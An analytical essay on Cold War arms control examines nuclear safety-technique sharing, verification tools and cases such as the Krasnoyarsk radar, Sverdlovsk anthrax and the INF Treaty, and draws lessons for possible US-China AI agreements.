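Ding (2024), in *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, asks why the United States managed to share safety techniques with some nuclear states and not with others. The main attempts went as follows:

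| Recipient | What the United States might have shared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | The basic idea of coded locks | American officials described it openly |
| Russia, 1994–2005 | Ways to keep warheads and nuclear material safe | Weapons laboratories worked together for years |
| China, 1990s | Locks, and ways to protect nuclear material | Laboratories held some exchanges from 1994 to 1999, but the United States did not share locks |
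| Pakistan, after 2001 | Locks | The United States helped with other security measures but withheld locks |

Ding's explanation is that complex techniques take more trust to share than simple ideas. A rival can learn a simple idea from a speech, and the speaker decides exactly what to reveal. Complex techniques are harder to pass on because much of the necessary knowledge is practical. Later locks sat deep inside the warhead, for instance, so explaining how to fit one could mean discussing the warhead's design. Engineers from both sides would have to work together, answer unexpected questions and judge which answers were safe to give. They were more likely to manage this if they already knew each other and trusted each other not to use the meetings for spying.

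By 1994, American and Russian weapons scientists had already worked side by side, measuring nuclear tests in 1988. They also agreed on security rules beforehand and shared general methods instead of specific designs. American scientists had less contact with China. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who took part in the exchanges, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that the 1949 revolution interrupted scientific collaboration until the early 1970s, and he describes China as a latecomer that was eager to learn. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the laboratory exchanges ended.

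Another danger is that making individual weapons safer might make the whole arsenal more dangerous. American officials feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to launch, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025).

These few cases support Ding's explanation but do not prove it. Russia in the 1990s was poor, accepted American money and no longer considered itself an enemy of the United States, so politics could explain both the trust and the transfer. The only success on the list between committed enemies involved a simple idea that one side could announce in public. Private contacts can also outlast official ones without replacing them. In July 2026 American and Chinese experts met outside Beijing at a nuclear security centre that their governments had opened together ten years earlier. Official engagement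 on the subject had stopped by then, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit group that was one of the meeting's hosts.

RAND applies the same reasoning to AI. It recommends that American and Chinese experts build relationships now, in case their governments later need to share complex safety techniques. But it warns that many of these techniques can also improve a system's abilities, a problem that was much smaller with nuclear locks, which did nothing to make a bomb more powerful. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, for example, could be used to train a model to carry them out. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs. Even a technique that only made AI more reliable might encourage a rival to use AI in weapons, much as locks might have affected Pakistan. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending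 on safety can similarly increase the overall risk, because developers respond by releasing less mature systems sooner.

RAND therefore suggests starting with subjects such as incident reporting and risk management, where experts can help each other without revealing how to build a better model. It concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American techniques eventually, but thinks even a few months' lead could matter. By Ding's account, a published safety method would be the easiest kind to share, because engineers wouldn't need to trust each other. But with AI, a method that is easy to share may also be easy to misuse, so governments would have to judge each technique separately.

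## How could enemies check each other's compliance?

A government loses little if its rival ignores a safety technique it has shared, but it could be in serious danger if it gives up weapons while the rival secretly keeps its own. Before limiting weapons, each superpower therefore usually wanted verification, a way to check that the other was complying. The most revealing checks required letting foreigners inspect a country's territory, which the Soviet government refused to allow for most of the Cold War.

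### When a check is good enough

Verification only has to catch the violations that matter, early enough for the other side to respond. American officials in the 1980s called this standard "effective verification."

How hard it is to check compliance depends on the weapon. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) recount that in 1932 the British Admiralty accepted that spies might miss a warship slightly over an agreed weight, because "large excess would be readily detected". They use similar reasoning to explain why a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons is easier to verify than a complete ban. A few hidden bombs add little to a hundred, but they could be decisive against a country that has none.

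Monitors also have to detect a violation early enough for the other side to respond. Suppose they have a 50 per cent chance each year of noticing a secret programme that needs five years to produce a dangerous number of weapons, and the other side needs two years to respond. The monitors then have three years to notice the programme, and an 87.5 per cent chance of doing so. If the programme needs only two years, the same monitors are nearly useless, because any warning will come too late. The *response window* is the time between detecting a violation and suffering a decisive disadvantage from it. It was long for battleships, which took years to build.

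### What each tool could see

The superpowers eventually used five main tools:

| Tool | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations | Underground explosions and their approximate size | Small explosions that resembled earthquakes |
| Satellites | Missile silos, submarines under construction, large radars | Anything under a roof or cloud, and launchers that moved at night |
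| Radar and signals collection | The flight of a test missile and the measurements it radioed to its engineers | Weapons that nobody tested, and signals in code |
| Data exchange | How many weapons a government said it had, and where | Anything the government left out |
| On-site inspection | The contents of a building or a missile canister | Places the inspectors had no right to visit |

The first three can serve as national technical means, while the last two need the other side's cooperation. Mayhew and colleagues stress that no single tool is reliable alone. Data exchange, for instance, is useful between enemies even though a government can lie. Once a government has listed every missile and its location, a single missile found anywhere else is evidence of cheating, and nobody has to count the rest. Under the treaties of the late 1980s and 1990s, the two sides tried to track each missile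 from when it entered the count until its owner destroyed or converted it.

The United States and the Soviet Union at first relied on national technical means, such as satellites and seismic sensors, to check compliance, so their negotiators looked for limits that each side could verify from outside the other's territory. The Limited Test Ban Treaty covered the environments in which each side could detect explosions from outside. The ABM Treaty regulated radars, which are hard to hide because they are large and take years to build. SALT I limited silos and submarines because satellites could count them reliably, but could not count missiles in a warehouse.

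A missile silo looks the same from above whether its missile carries one warhead or several, so counting silos didn't show how many warheads each side had. SALT I let both governments keep adding warheads. SALT II, which they signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, limited launchers for multiple-warhead missiles. Monitors couldn't look inside a missile, but their radars could observe tests, so the negotiators agreed that if either side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type would count as carrying them.

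### Too little transparency or too much

Two rivals could often save money by agreeing to limit their arms, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat, is incomplete, because a government could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. But inspectors who can tell whether a state is cheating can usually learn other things too, such as where its defences are weak. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather use what it learns to attack or to win an arms race.

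Imagine a scale from 0 to 1 for the chance that monitors notice a secret arms programme in a given period. A simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model, with invented numbers, shows how much monitoring a deal needs:

- **The temptation.** The programme would cost the state 1.2 units and has a 20 per cent chance of success. Success would leave the state 40 units better off than if its rival caught and punished it. The expected gain is 0.2 × 40 − 1.2 = 6.8 units.
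- **The risk.** The deal is worth 10 units to the state. It loses them if the programme succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes obvious, or if the programme fails and the monitors notice it. If *p* is the chance that they notice, the expected loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8*p*).
- **The minimum.** The expected loss is at least as large as the gain when *p* is 0.6 or more.

Now suppose the state could safely admit only enough inspectors to give its rival a 0.4 chance of noticing cheating. Deterrence requires a 0.6 chance, so no deal is possible, even though both governments would be better off with one.

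This could change in two ways. The rival's satellites might improve until they reach 0.6 alone, so the state wouldn't have to admit inspectors. Or someone might design an inspection that reveals less about everything else, so the state could safely allow 0.6 or more.

The model also implies that if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, a deal would be possible however great the temptation to cheat. The prospects for a deal therefore depend mainly on which other secrets inspectors might see while checking compliance. A ban on producing bomb material would be easier to check than a ban on making it into bombs, because enrichment plants are large and few, while a government could assemble a bomb at any of many military bases, each of which has other secrets.

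The model assumes that monitors can miss cheating but never mistake innocent activity for it. This fits the Cold War badly, since much of the argument in the test-ban talks was about earthquakes that looked like explosions. False alarms make a deal harder to keep because a government may punish a rival that has done nothing wrong.

### Iraq and the battleships

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations. One is the attempt to disarm Iraq between the Gulf War of 1991 and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction involved Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and protected him personally. Saddam had good reason to worry, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly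 used their visits to coordinate with people plotting against him. In captured recordings, his officials discuss whether admitting inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials concluded from the obstruction that Iraq was hiding weapons.

The evidence about Saddam's motives is strong. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the war would not have happened without this trade-off. That assumes Washington would have left Saddam in power once it was sure he had no weapons, though it had spent years trying to have him overthrown. Iraq also planned to restart its programmes after sanctions ended, so the intrusive inspections would have had to be permanent.

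Their second case is the period between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. A spy could easily see a battleship in a shipyard, but factories that made civilian aircraft could switch quickly to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked a limit on air forces. Britain refused to admit them. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty feared that inspectors would expose the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials similarly worried that Japan would learn too much about their defences in the Philippines.

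### What satellites changed

In 1951 the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to conceal weapons, but would also expose more American secrets. The Soviet government made the same point publicly at the United Nations in 1959. Ideology alone does not explain Soviet resistance to inspectors, because that same year the government accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect.

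The clearest comparison is between SALT I and an earlier proposal called the Freeze. In 1964 the United States proposed that both sides stop adding to their missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive inspections to check compliance. Moscow refused. In an appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman show that American officials did not want the inspections either, partly because they feared Soviet visitors might learn how American warheads were designed to get past defences. But without inspections, they could not be confident that the Soviets were complying. By the time of SALT I, satellites had improved enough for Washington to drop its demand for inspectors, and the negotiators chose to limit launchers, which satellites could count.

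Satellites made it possible to verify SALT I, but they were not the only change. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960 and had improved gradually. Better satellites explain why the United States could sign without inspections, but not why the Soviet Union wanted to sign. Parity probably mattered more to the Soviet decision, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviets behind in numbers.

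A broader weakness is that nobody can measure the two thresholds directly. Coe and Vaynman infer them from what officials said during negotiations, and officials who oppose a deal for other reasons may complain about spies or cheating instead. The three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the cases matter, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending better monitoring would have prevented.

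### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 American analysts identified a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) describes how they studied it. By comparing the unfinished buildings with similar radars elsewhere, they estimated that work had started two to two-and-a-half years before. The antennas tilted at 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet early-warning radars, while those of the Moscow missile defence radars tilted at 25 or 30. The analysts concluded that the new radar was for early warning.

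The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk broke the ABM Treaty's rule on early-warning radars because it was about 760 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia. American officials publicly stressed that such a radar could help direct a national missile defence. But in an internal 1986 report, summarised in *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010), the CIA wrote that the Soviets wanted to close a gap in their warning system and had chosen the site to save money and be near transport.

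Soviet officials claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In an internal note of 24 December 1986, Katayev (1986), an arms specialist on the Communist Party's staff, admitted that the radar contradicted the treaty. The following September the Soviets let members of the US Congress visit and take more than a thousand photographs, and in October Gorbachev offered to halt construction for a year. Washington insisted that the Soviets dismantle the radar, and in August 1988 it declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until they did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

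On 23 October 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", openly violated the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) quotes him as saying that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this, because Shevardnadze had signed a memorandum two years earlier on the concessions Moscow might demand in return for action on the radar.

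Verification worked in the sense that it warned the United States with plenty of time to respond. Satellites missed the site, which included a building about 86 metres high, for at least two years, but the Soviets never finished the radar. They took another six years to admit the violation. Better photographs would not have shortened the dispute much, because the two governments already agreed that the building existed and were arguing about what it was for.

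### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, had no inspection system. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, and signed the convention on 10 April 1972. It took effect in March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*.

At about the same time, the Soviet Union was starting a larger programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971 and the programme's start to about 1972. Its scientists used genetic engineering to try to make germs better suited to war. Many worked for Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research.

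The first public clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk after maintenance workers failed to replace a filter. At least 68 people died. That October, a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with links to Soviet émigrés published a brief report of a germ accident. American intelligence already had satellite photographs and intercepted signals from that spring, but nobody had known what to look for in them. As more reports appeared, analysts went back to this material and found evidence of roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the Soviet defence minister, as Wampler and Blanton (2001) describe in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*.

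Even then the evidence was inconclusive. The Soviets blamed tainted meat, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the CIA had consulted, found their account plausible for years. He changed his mind only after visiting Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. Most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, and tissue samples showed they had inhaled the anthrax spores.

The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became known through people who had worked in it. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described it. The American and British ambassadors protested in Moscow on 14 May 1990. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) traces the response through Kremlin documents. Shevardnadze's talking points for his American counterpart that August included "We have no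 biological weapons." Western experts first visited in January 1991 and left more suspicious. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation, though later Russian officials have denied it again.

The Biological Weapons Convention failed the verification standard that the ABM Treaty met. The Soviets ran their biological weapons programme for well over a decade before anyone outside understood how large it was. A satellite can photograph a laboratory but can't show whether the people inside are making vaccines or weapons. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores the verification arrangements of arms control agreements from 0 to 100 and gives the convention 18.82. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, but the convention's low ranking is hard to dispute.

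### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, scores 53.74 on the same index. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites alone could not verify this, because many of the missiles travelled on mobile launchers. Inspectors therefore visited bases to check each side's declarations, watched missiles being destroyed, and could return at short notice. Each side also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories.

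The hardest problem was a factory where the Soviets had made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had identical first stages, and opening every canister to tell them apart would have exposed the SS-25's design. American engineers used a type of X-ray sensor at the factory gate to measure the second stage, which differed between the two. Inspectors could then identify an SS-20 without learning much about an SS-25. This is the best example of inspection design increasing how much monitoring a state could safely allow.

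The United States at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". As the Soviets became more likely to accept, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would gain the same access to American stealth technology and radar. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether, but the United States settled for much narrower access.

Soviet evidence partly supports the view that the inspections followed from better relations. Coe and Vaynman describe a Politburo meeting in August 1986 about inspecting conventional forces in Europe. Marshal Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, objected that inspectors would "see all that shame", meaning the poor state of Soviet divisions. The political leaders overruled him because they had decided that inspections would embarrass the army without making the country much less safe. Coe and Vaynman treat this as a more accurate estimate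 of the military risk. But a government that expects an attack has good reason to hide weak divisions, so Gorbachev's less hostile view of the West probably made inspections look safer.

Other evidence suggests better relations were not the whole explanation. The Pentagon asked its engineers for ways to monitor factory gates in late 1983, when the missile talks had just collapsed and relations were terrible. The two governments signed the INF Treaty while still arguing about the Krasnoyarsk radar. In the last weeks of negotiation, the United States was trying to keep Soviet inspectors out of some of its sites.

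Better relations did not make the Soviet government open about everything. In 1990, Soviet and American inspectors were visiting each other's missile sites, but Soviet leaders were still lying about biological weapons. The following year, the United States opposed routine inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, mainly to protect its own biodefence research.

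## Does the record show that ideology did not matter?

The Soviet leaders who admitted American missile inspectors in the late 1980s were also abandoning parts of their ideology. The INF Treaty is therefore weaker evidence than the test ban that committed ideological enemies can agree. The many proposals that failed, and the advantages officials hoped to gain from those that succeeded, are also grounds for doubt. The record suggests that ideology did matter. It made agreements harder to reach, especially those that needed inspectors, but did not rule out narrower ones. The treaties did not become any safer when the ideological conflict ended.

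### Proposals that failed

People remember treaties better than abandoned drafts, so a list of Cold War agreements makes cooperation look easier than it was. The most ambitious failure was the Baruch Plan, which Truman's delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented to the United Nations in June 1946. It proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, starting with uranium mining. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to prevent this. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

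Five days later Gromyko, then the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, in which governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks, then work out controls. Only the United States had any stocks, so each side was asking the other to go first. Neither stopped its own programme. The Americans tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, and Stalin had already ordered a crash effort to build one. At the end of the year the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan got no further.

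Ideology explains part of this, because foreigners would have run mines and factories inside a closed, state-owned economy. But any government without a bomb might have refused to give up its chance of building one while its rival still had bombs and knew how to make them.

The disarmament talks of the 1950s came closer. On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union accepted much of a British and French plan for reducing armies and abolishing nuclear weapons, and offered control posts at ports, railway junctions and airfields. That September the United States put all its earlier proposals on hold. Using declassified American documents, Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, concludes that Washington did not want an agreement at the time. He describes the difference with two standard games, in which a government ranks four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

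| Outcome for one government | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| It arms and the rival doesn't | 4 | 4 |
| Neither arms | 3 | 2 |
| Both arm | 2 | 3 |
| The rival arms and it doesn't | 1 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, both governments would prefer a deal to an arms race, but each fears that the other will cheat, so reliable verification can help. In deadlock, at least one government would rather keep arming even if it were certain that its rival would comply, and that is enough to prevent a deal.

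Evangelista attributes the American position to domestic political pressure for more weapons, and doubts that leaders simply misjudged their enemy. If he is right, ideology was not the main obstacle in 1955. But American officials did have a good objection to the Soviet offer. Nobody knew how to find hidden bombs, as the Soviets admitted in their proposal.

SALT II is a better example of rivalry defeating an agreement. President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed it in June 1979, and its ratification by the Senate was already in doubt when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December to secure communist rule there. Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the Senate never voted on the treaty. Even so, both governments kept roughly to its limits until 1986, when Reagan announced that the United States would no longer do so.

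These failures make agreement look less likely in any given case, though they don't show that enmity rules it out. Nobody can calculate a success rate from them, because it would depend on what counts as an attempt. The five years of talks on a comprehensive test ban, for example, could count as one failure, several failures, or part of the success that produced the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty.

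### Arms control as a way to compete

Some officials who supported arms control were trying to win the arms race. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer distinguishes people who want stability and oppose weapons that make a first strike tempting from people who want an advantage and try to limit the rival more than themselves. Nixon's government contained both, and Kissinger wanted some of each. In May 1969 he told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best."

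During the ABM negotiations, some Pentagon officials wanted a large advantage over the Soviets. In 1971, a year after the United States had proposed equal limits, Laird and Packard wanted four American missile defence sites for every Soviet one. American negotiators eventually fell back to two for one. The Pentagon then suggested putting short-range interceptors beside every American missile silo, which would have required thousands of interceptors and hundreds of radars, while the Soviets kept only their system around Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger rejected this because they had concluded that Moscow would accept only equality.

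The final text still gave these officials much of what they wanted. A total ban on missile defences would have been easier to verify, because any test would have violated it, but they preferred to risk more Soviet cheating so that the United States could keep testing. The treaty did not ban research on new kinds of defence. The officials also insisted on the withdrawal clause, which the Soviet negotiators considered unnecessary. In Maurer's account, the American officials saw the treaty as a way to hold the Soviets back until American technology had improved and Congress was willing to pay for it.

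Two governments can both expect to gain an edge over each other from the same treaty if they value different things or disagree about the future. Maurer's example is the naval treaty of 1922, which let the United States have ten tons of battleship for every six of Japan's. In return, the Americans promised not to fortify their bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan stronger in its own region.

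David Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, finds the same motive on the Soviet side but draws a much more pessimistic conclusion. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, is vice president of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation that also published Dodge and Hochberg's article. He argues that Moscow used the ABM Treaty to slow American technology while it built more large missiles, and that American officials wrongly believed both sides had accepted mutual vulnerability. Some officials did believe this, but Laird and Packard were trying to use arms control against the Soviets in much the same way. The treaty still lasted thirty years, which suggests that seeking an advantage does not make arms control impossible. Maurer concedes, however, that the evidence about Soviet motives is limited and mixed.

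An agreement reached from mixed motives is still cooperative in Schelling and Halperin's sense, which requires only that potential enemies act together to reduce the danger or cost of war. Even a proposal that nobody expects the other side to accept can lead to a treaty. Perkovich recounts in *No Losers* that Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, persuaded Reagan in 1981 to propose eliminating intermediate-range missiles, partly because Congress was more willing to fund new weapons if the government appeared to be seeking arms control. Six years later Gorbachev surprised Washington by agreeing. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

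Motives probably matter more to how long an agreement lasts. An official who supports a treaty because it holds back a rival will want to leave once it holds back his own country more. By the late 1990s many American supporters of missile defence thought that had happened.

### Gray's paradox

According to Trachtenberg, Colin Gray often said that arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States could easily sign a treaty limiting British or French weapons, but it doesn't fear those weapons. Russia and China, which it does fear, have aims that conflict with its own, so Trachtenberg expects any treaty with them to be either unobtainable or bad for American security.

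If agreement were possible only between friends, the Cold War treaties should have come when the two sides had little to fear from each other. For most of them, this was not so:

| Agreement | Signed | Signs of hostility | Signs of better relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | The Cuban Missile Crisis the previous October | The hotline agreement in June |
| NPT | July 1968 | Soviet weapons were helping North Vietnam fight American troops | An announcement of arms talks the same day |
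| ABM Treaty | May 1972 | The United States had just mined harbours in North Vietnam that Soviet ships used | The first visit to Moscow by an American president |
| INF Treaty | December 1987 | The Soviet army was fighting guerrillas in Afghanistan whom the United States had armed | Three summits in just over two years |
| START I, which cut long-range weapons | July 1991 | Few | The end of Soviet control over Eastern Europe |

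A weaker version of the paradox fits the dates quite well. The test ban and the ABM Treaty left the superpowers free to keep building missiles. The first treaty to require large cuts in long-range weapons was signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. Perkovich reports that the United States once had about 31,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 40,000, and that the United States and Russia now have roughly 4,000 each. Most of that reduction came after 1987, when the enmity was fading or had ended.

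Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue that states reach agreements in good times and bad. They cite the INF Treaty as an agreement negotiated in bad times and SALT I as a product of détente. The INF Treaty is a debatable example, since the talks broke down when relations were at their worst and succeeded after relations had improved. But Egel and Vaynman also note that negotiations often last for years, through changes of leader and of mood, so a government that waits for better relations before starting may miss its chance. The 1963 treaty supports this point, because Khrushchev accepted a type of ban that Western governments had been proposing for years.

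They also argue that governments can comply without trusting each other, as long as each believes that the other sees some benefit in an agreement. President Johnson made that kind of argument in a secret letter to Kosygin in January 1967, which Perkovich quotes. He wrote that he was under great pressure to build defences and more offensive weapons. If he did, he expected the Soviets to feel compelled to do the same, at "colossal costs" to both and with little gain in security.

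Perkovich's own reply to the paradox is that restraint can improve relations as well as depend on them. One possible example is Reagan and Gorbachev's joint declaration in November 1985 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the statement with helping to create the conditions for the treaties of 1987 and 1991. This is hard to test, because Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on weapons and reform his country. The 1970s are a counterexample. The superpowers signed two major agreements in 1972 and were bitterly hostile again by 1980, though they might have been more hostile without the agreements.

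In Trachtenberg's version of the paradox, enemies can agree to treaties, but those treaties will harm American interests. The dispute is therefore about results. The INF Treaty removed more Soviet missiles than American ones, and its inspectors gave Washington information it could not otherwise have obtained, so it is difficult to see how the treaty harmed American interests. He has a stronger case with the ABM Treaty, because the Soviets kept building missiles that could threaten American silos after it was signed. But the treaty did not limit those missiles, and the Soviets might have built even more if they had also faced large American defences.

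### Do closed states cheat?

Another objection is that an agreement between a democracy and a dictatorship binds only the democracy. An American president who ordered a secret violation would have to worry about Congress, the courts, the press and officials who might talk, while a Soviet leader had much less to fear. Trachtenberg says Moscow exploited the American habit of complying, and he also lists later Russian violations.

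Dodge and Hochberg make the same claim about China and AI. They write that Beijing favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". In their view, American law would force US companies to comply, while the Communist Party would protect violators in China. They compare this with Soviet arms control and with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which disarmed it after the First World War. They cite China's record on trade agreements, but offer no direct evidence of what its leaders intend to do about an AI agreement that doesn't yet exist.

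The German example does not fit Dodge and Hochberg's argument well. Germany began rearming secretly in the 1920s, when it was a parliamentary democracy. Journalists exposed some of this, as the argument would predict, but in 1931 a court sent the editor Carl von Ossietzky to prison for publishing an article about secret military aviation. Dodge and Hochberg also say that other governments knew about the violations and lacked the will to act, a problem that better information would not have solved.

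Perkovich accepts part of the objection. He thinks cheating may be less risky for states without competing parties or free media, and he notes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. Withdrawal is open and usually legal, so the other side knows it has happened, but it still loses what it bargained for. Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear agreement when President Donald Trump abandoned it, and Russia was complying with the ABM Treaty when the United States withdrew.

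The usual reply to the claim about cheating is that verification makes a rival's honesty less important. Soviet violations fit this fairly well. The largest violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, while American satellites found the radar near Krasnoyarsk early enough for the United States to respond. Closed states therefore seem more likely to cheat, but the danger depends heavily on whether others can catch them early and are prepared to respond.

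Cheating doesn't always make an agreement worthless. Egel and Vaynman note that the superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty and START I while the United States was still complaining about violations of earlier treaties. They also discuss the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights. American officials had doubted Russian compliance since at least 2010, yet in 2014 the flights gave them important information about Russian activities in Ukraine. The officials could share this information with allies more easily than secret intelligence. But Dodge and Hochberg argue that a government that obeys a limit on a weapon learns less about that weapon, while a rival that secretly ignores the limit learns more and may gain an advantage. The ABM Treaty reduced that risk by letting both sides continue testing.

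### How Soviet doctrine changed

Perhaps the strongest reason to think ideology mattered is that Soviet beliefs changed before each major agreement. Until 1956, official doctrine held that capitalism would make another great war inevitable, so Soviet leaders had little reason to think treaties could prevent one. Before the ABM Treaty, enough of them had to give up the idea that missile defences were harmless. They also had to change how they thought about secrecy before they would accept American missile inspectors.

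Soviet secrecy was partly ideological. According to Egel and Vaynman, early Soviet negotiators worried about attacks on military sites, but also believed that openness to the West would lead Soviet citizens to doubt the system's authority. In the mid-1980s, Soviet leaders changed their view of how much secrecy they needed, which made it easier to accept inspectors. Egel and Vaynman describe this as only one cause of the change, and the Soviet acceptance of inspections in Antarctica shows that military secrets mattered too.

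The test ban, the NPT and the ABM Treaty all came while the Communist Party still officially defined peaceful coexistence as a form of class struggle, a definition it dropped in 1986. The timing suggests that Soviet leaders had to revise their beliefs about war and weapons to reach those agreements, but not their aim of defeating capitalism. Only the INF Treaty and START I, which required large reductions and intrusive inspections, came after they had begun to revise that aim too.

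Beliefs about means and ends aren't always easy to separate. Lenin taught that capitalism leads to war, so Khrushchev was revising a central part of Soviet ideology when he denied that war was inevitable. American officials had to change their minds as well. If they had kept to the view in NSC-68 that atomic control had to wait for a drastic change in Soviet policy, they might not have looked for smaller agreements.

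A Chinese scholar, Wu Riqiang, makes a similar argument about his own country. *Back from the Brink* (Peczeli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), a bibliography for a conference at an American weapons laboratory, summarises his view that China has traditionally seen arms control as a way for others to restrain it. Wu thinks China needs to recognise that nuclear powers share an interest in avoiding war and arms races, and that reassuring a rival can help. He asks Washington to encourage this by showing restraint with its own strategic weapons. His proposal would require a large change in Chinese military thinking, but not a change in China's political system.

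### After communism

If communism had been the main obstacle to arms control, agreements should have become easier to reach after 1991. For a few years they did. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, analysed 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021, using a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. In the 1990s, governments made 17 agreements that let an independent body or another party verify compliance, rather than relying on states' own reports or on consultation. They made no such agreements in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. Almost 40 per cent of the 128 agreements had no oversight of any kind.

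These counts come from a two-day research event and depend on how the researchers classified each treaty. They also count a small regional agreement the same as a major nuclear treaty. Still, the contrast between the 1990s and the 2000s is large. Wan and colleagues think verified agreements need mutual trust at a time when each side is highly vulnerable to the other. But Washington and Moscow were on fairly good terms in 2002, when they signed a treaty that required them to reduce their deployed warheads but had no verification rules of its own. Some governments may have stopped asking for verification because they were less afraid of each other. That would explain the lack of new verified treaties better than a loss of trust, at least in the early 2000s.

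The end of the ABM Treaty is the clearest evidence that friendlier relations do not protect an agreement. President Bill Clinton tried to change the treaty to allow more American missile defences, and Russia refused. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty ended the following June. His officials wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran, and the United States cared less about Russian objections than it once had. The two countries were still vulnerable to each other's missiles, but many Americans no longer thought this required a treaty.

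The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned. Perkovich suggests that Russia may have come to see the treaty as unfair because the military balance had changed since 1987. He does not excuse the cheating, but he thinks treaties need adjustment when they begin to favour one side.

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, after its invasion of Ukraine had ruined relations. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to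 its limits for another year if the United States did too, but Donald Trump ignored the offer and said he wanted a new treaty that included China.

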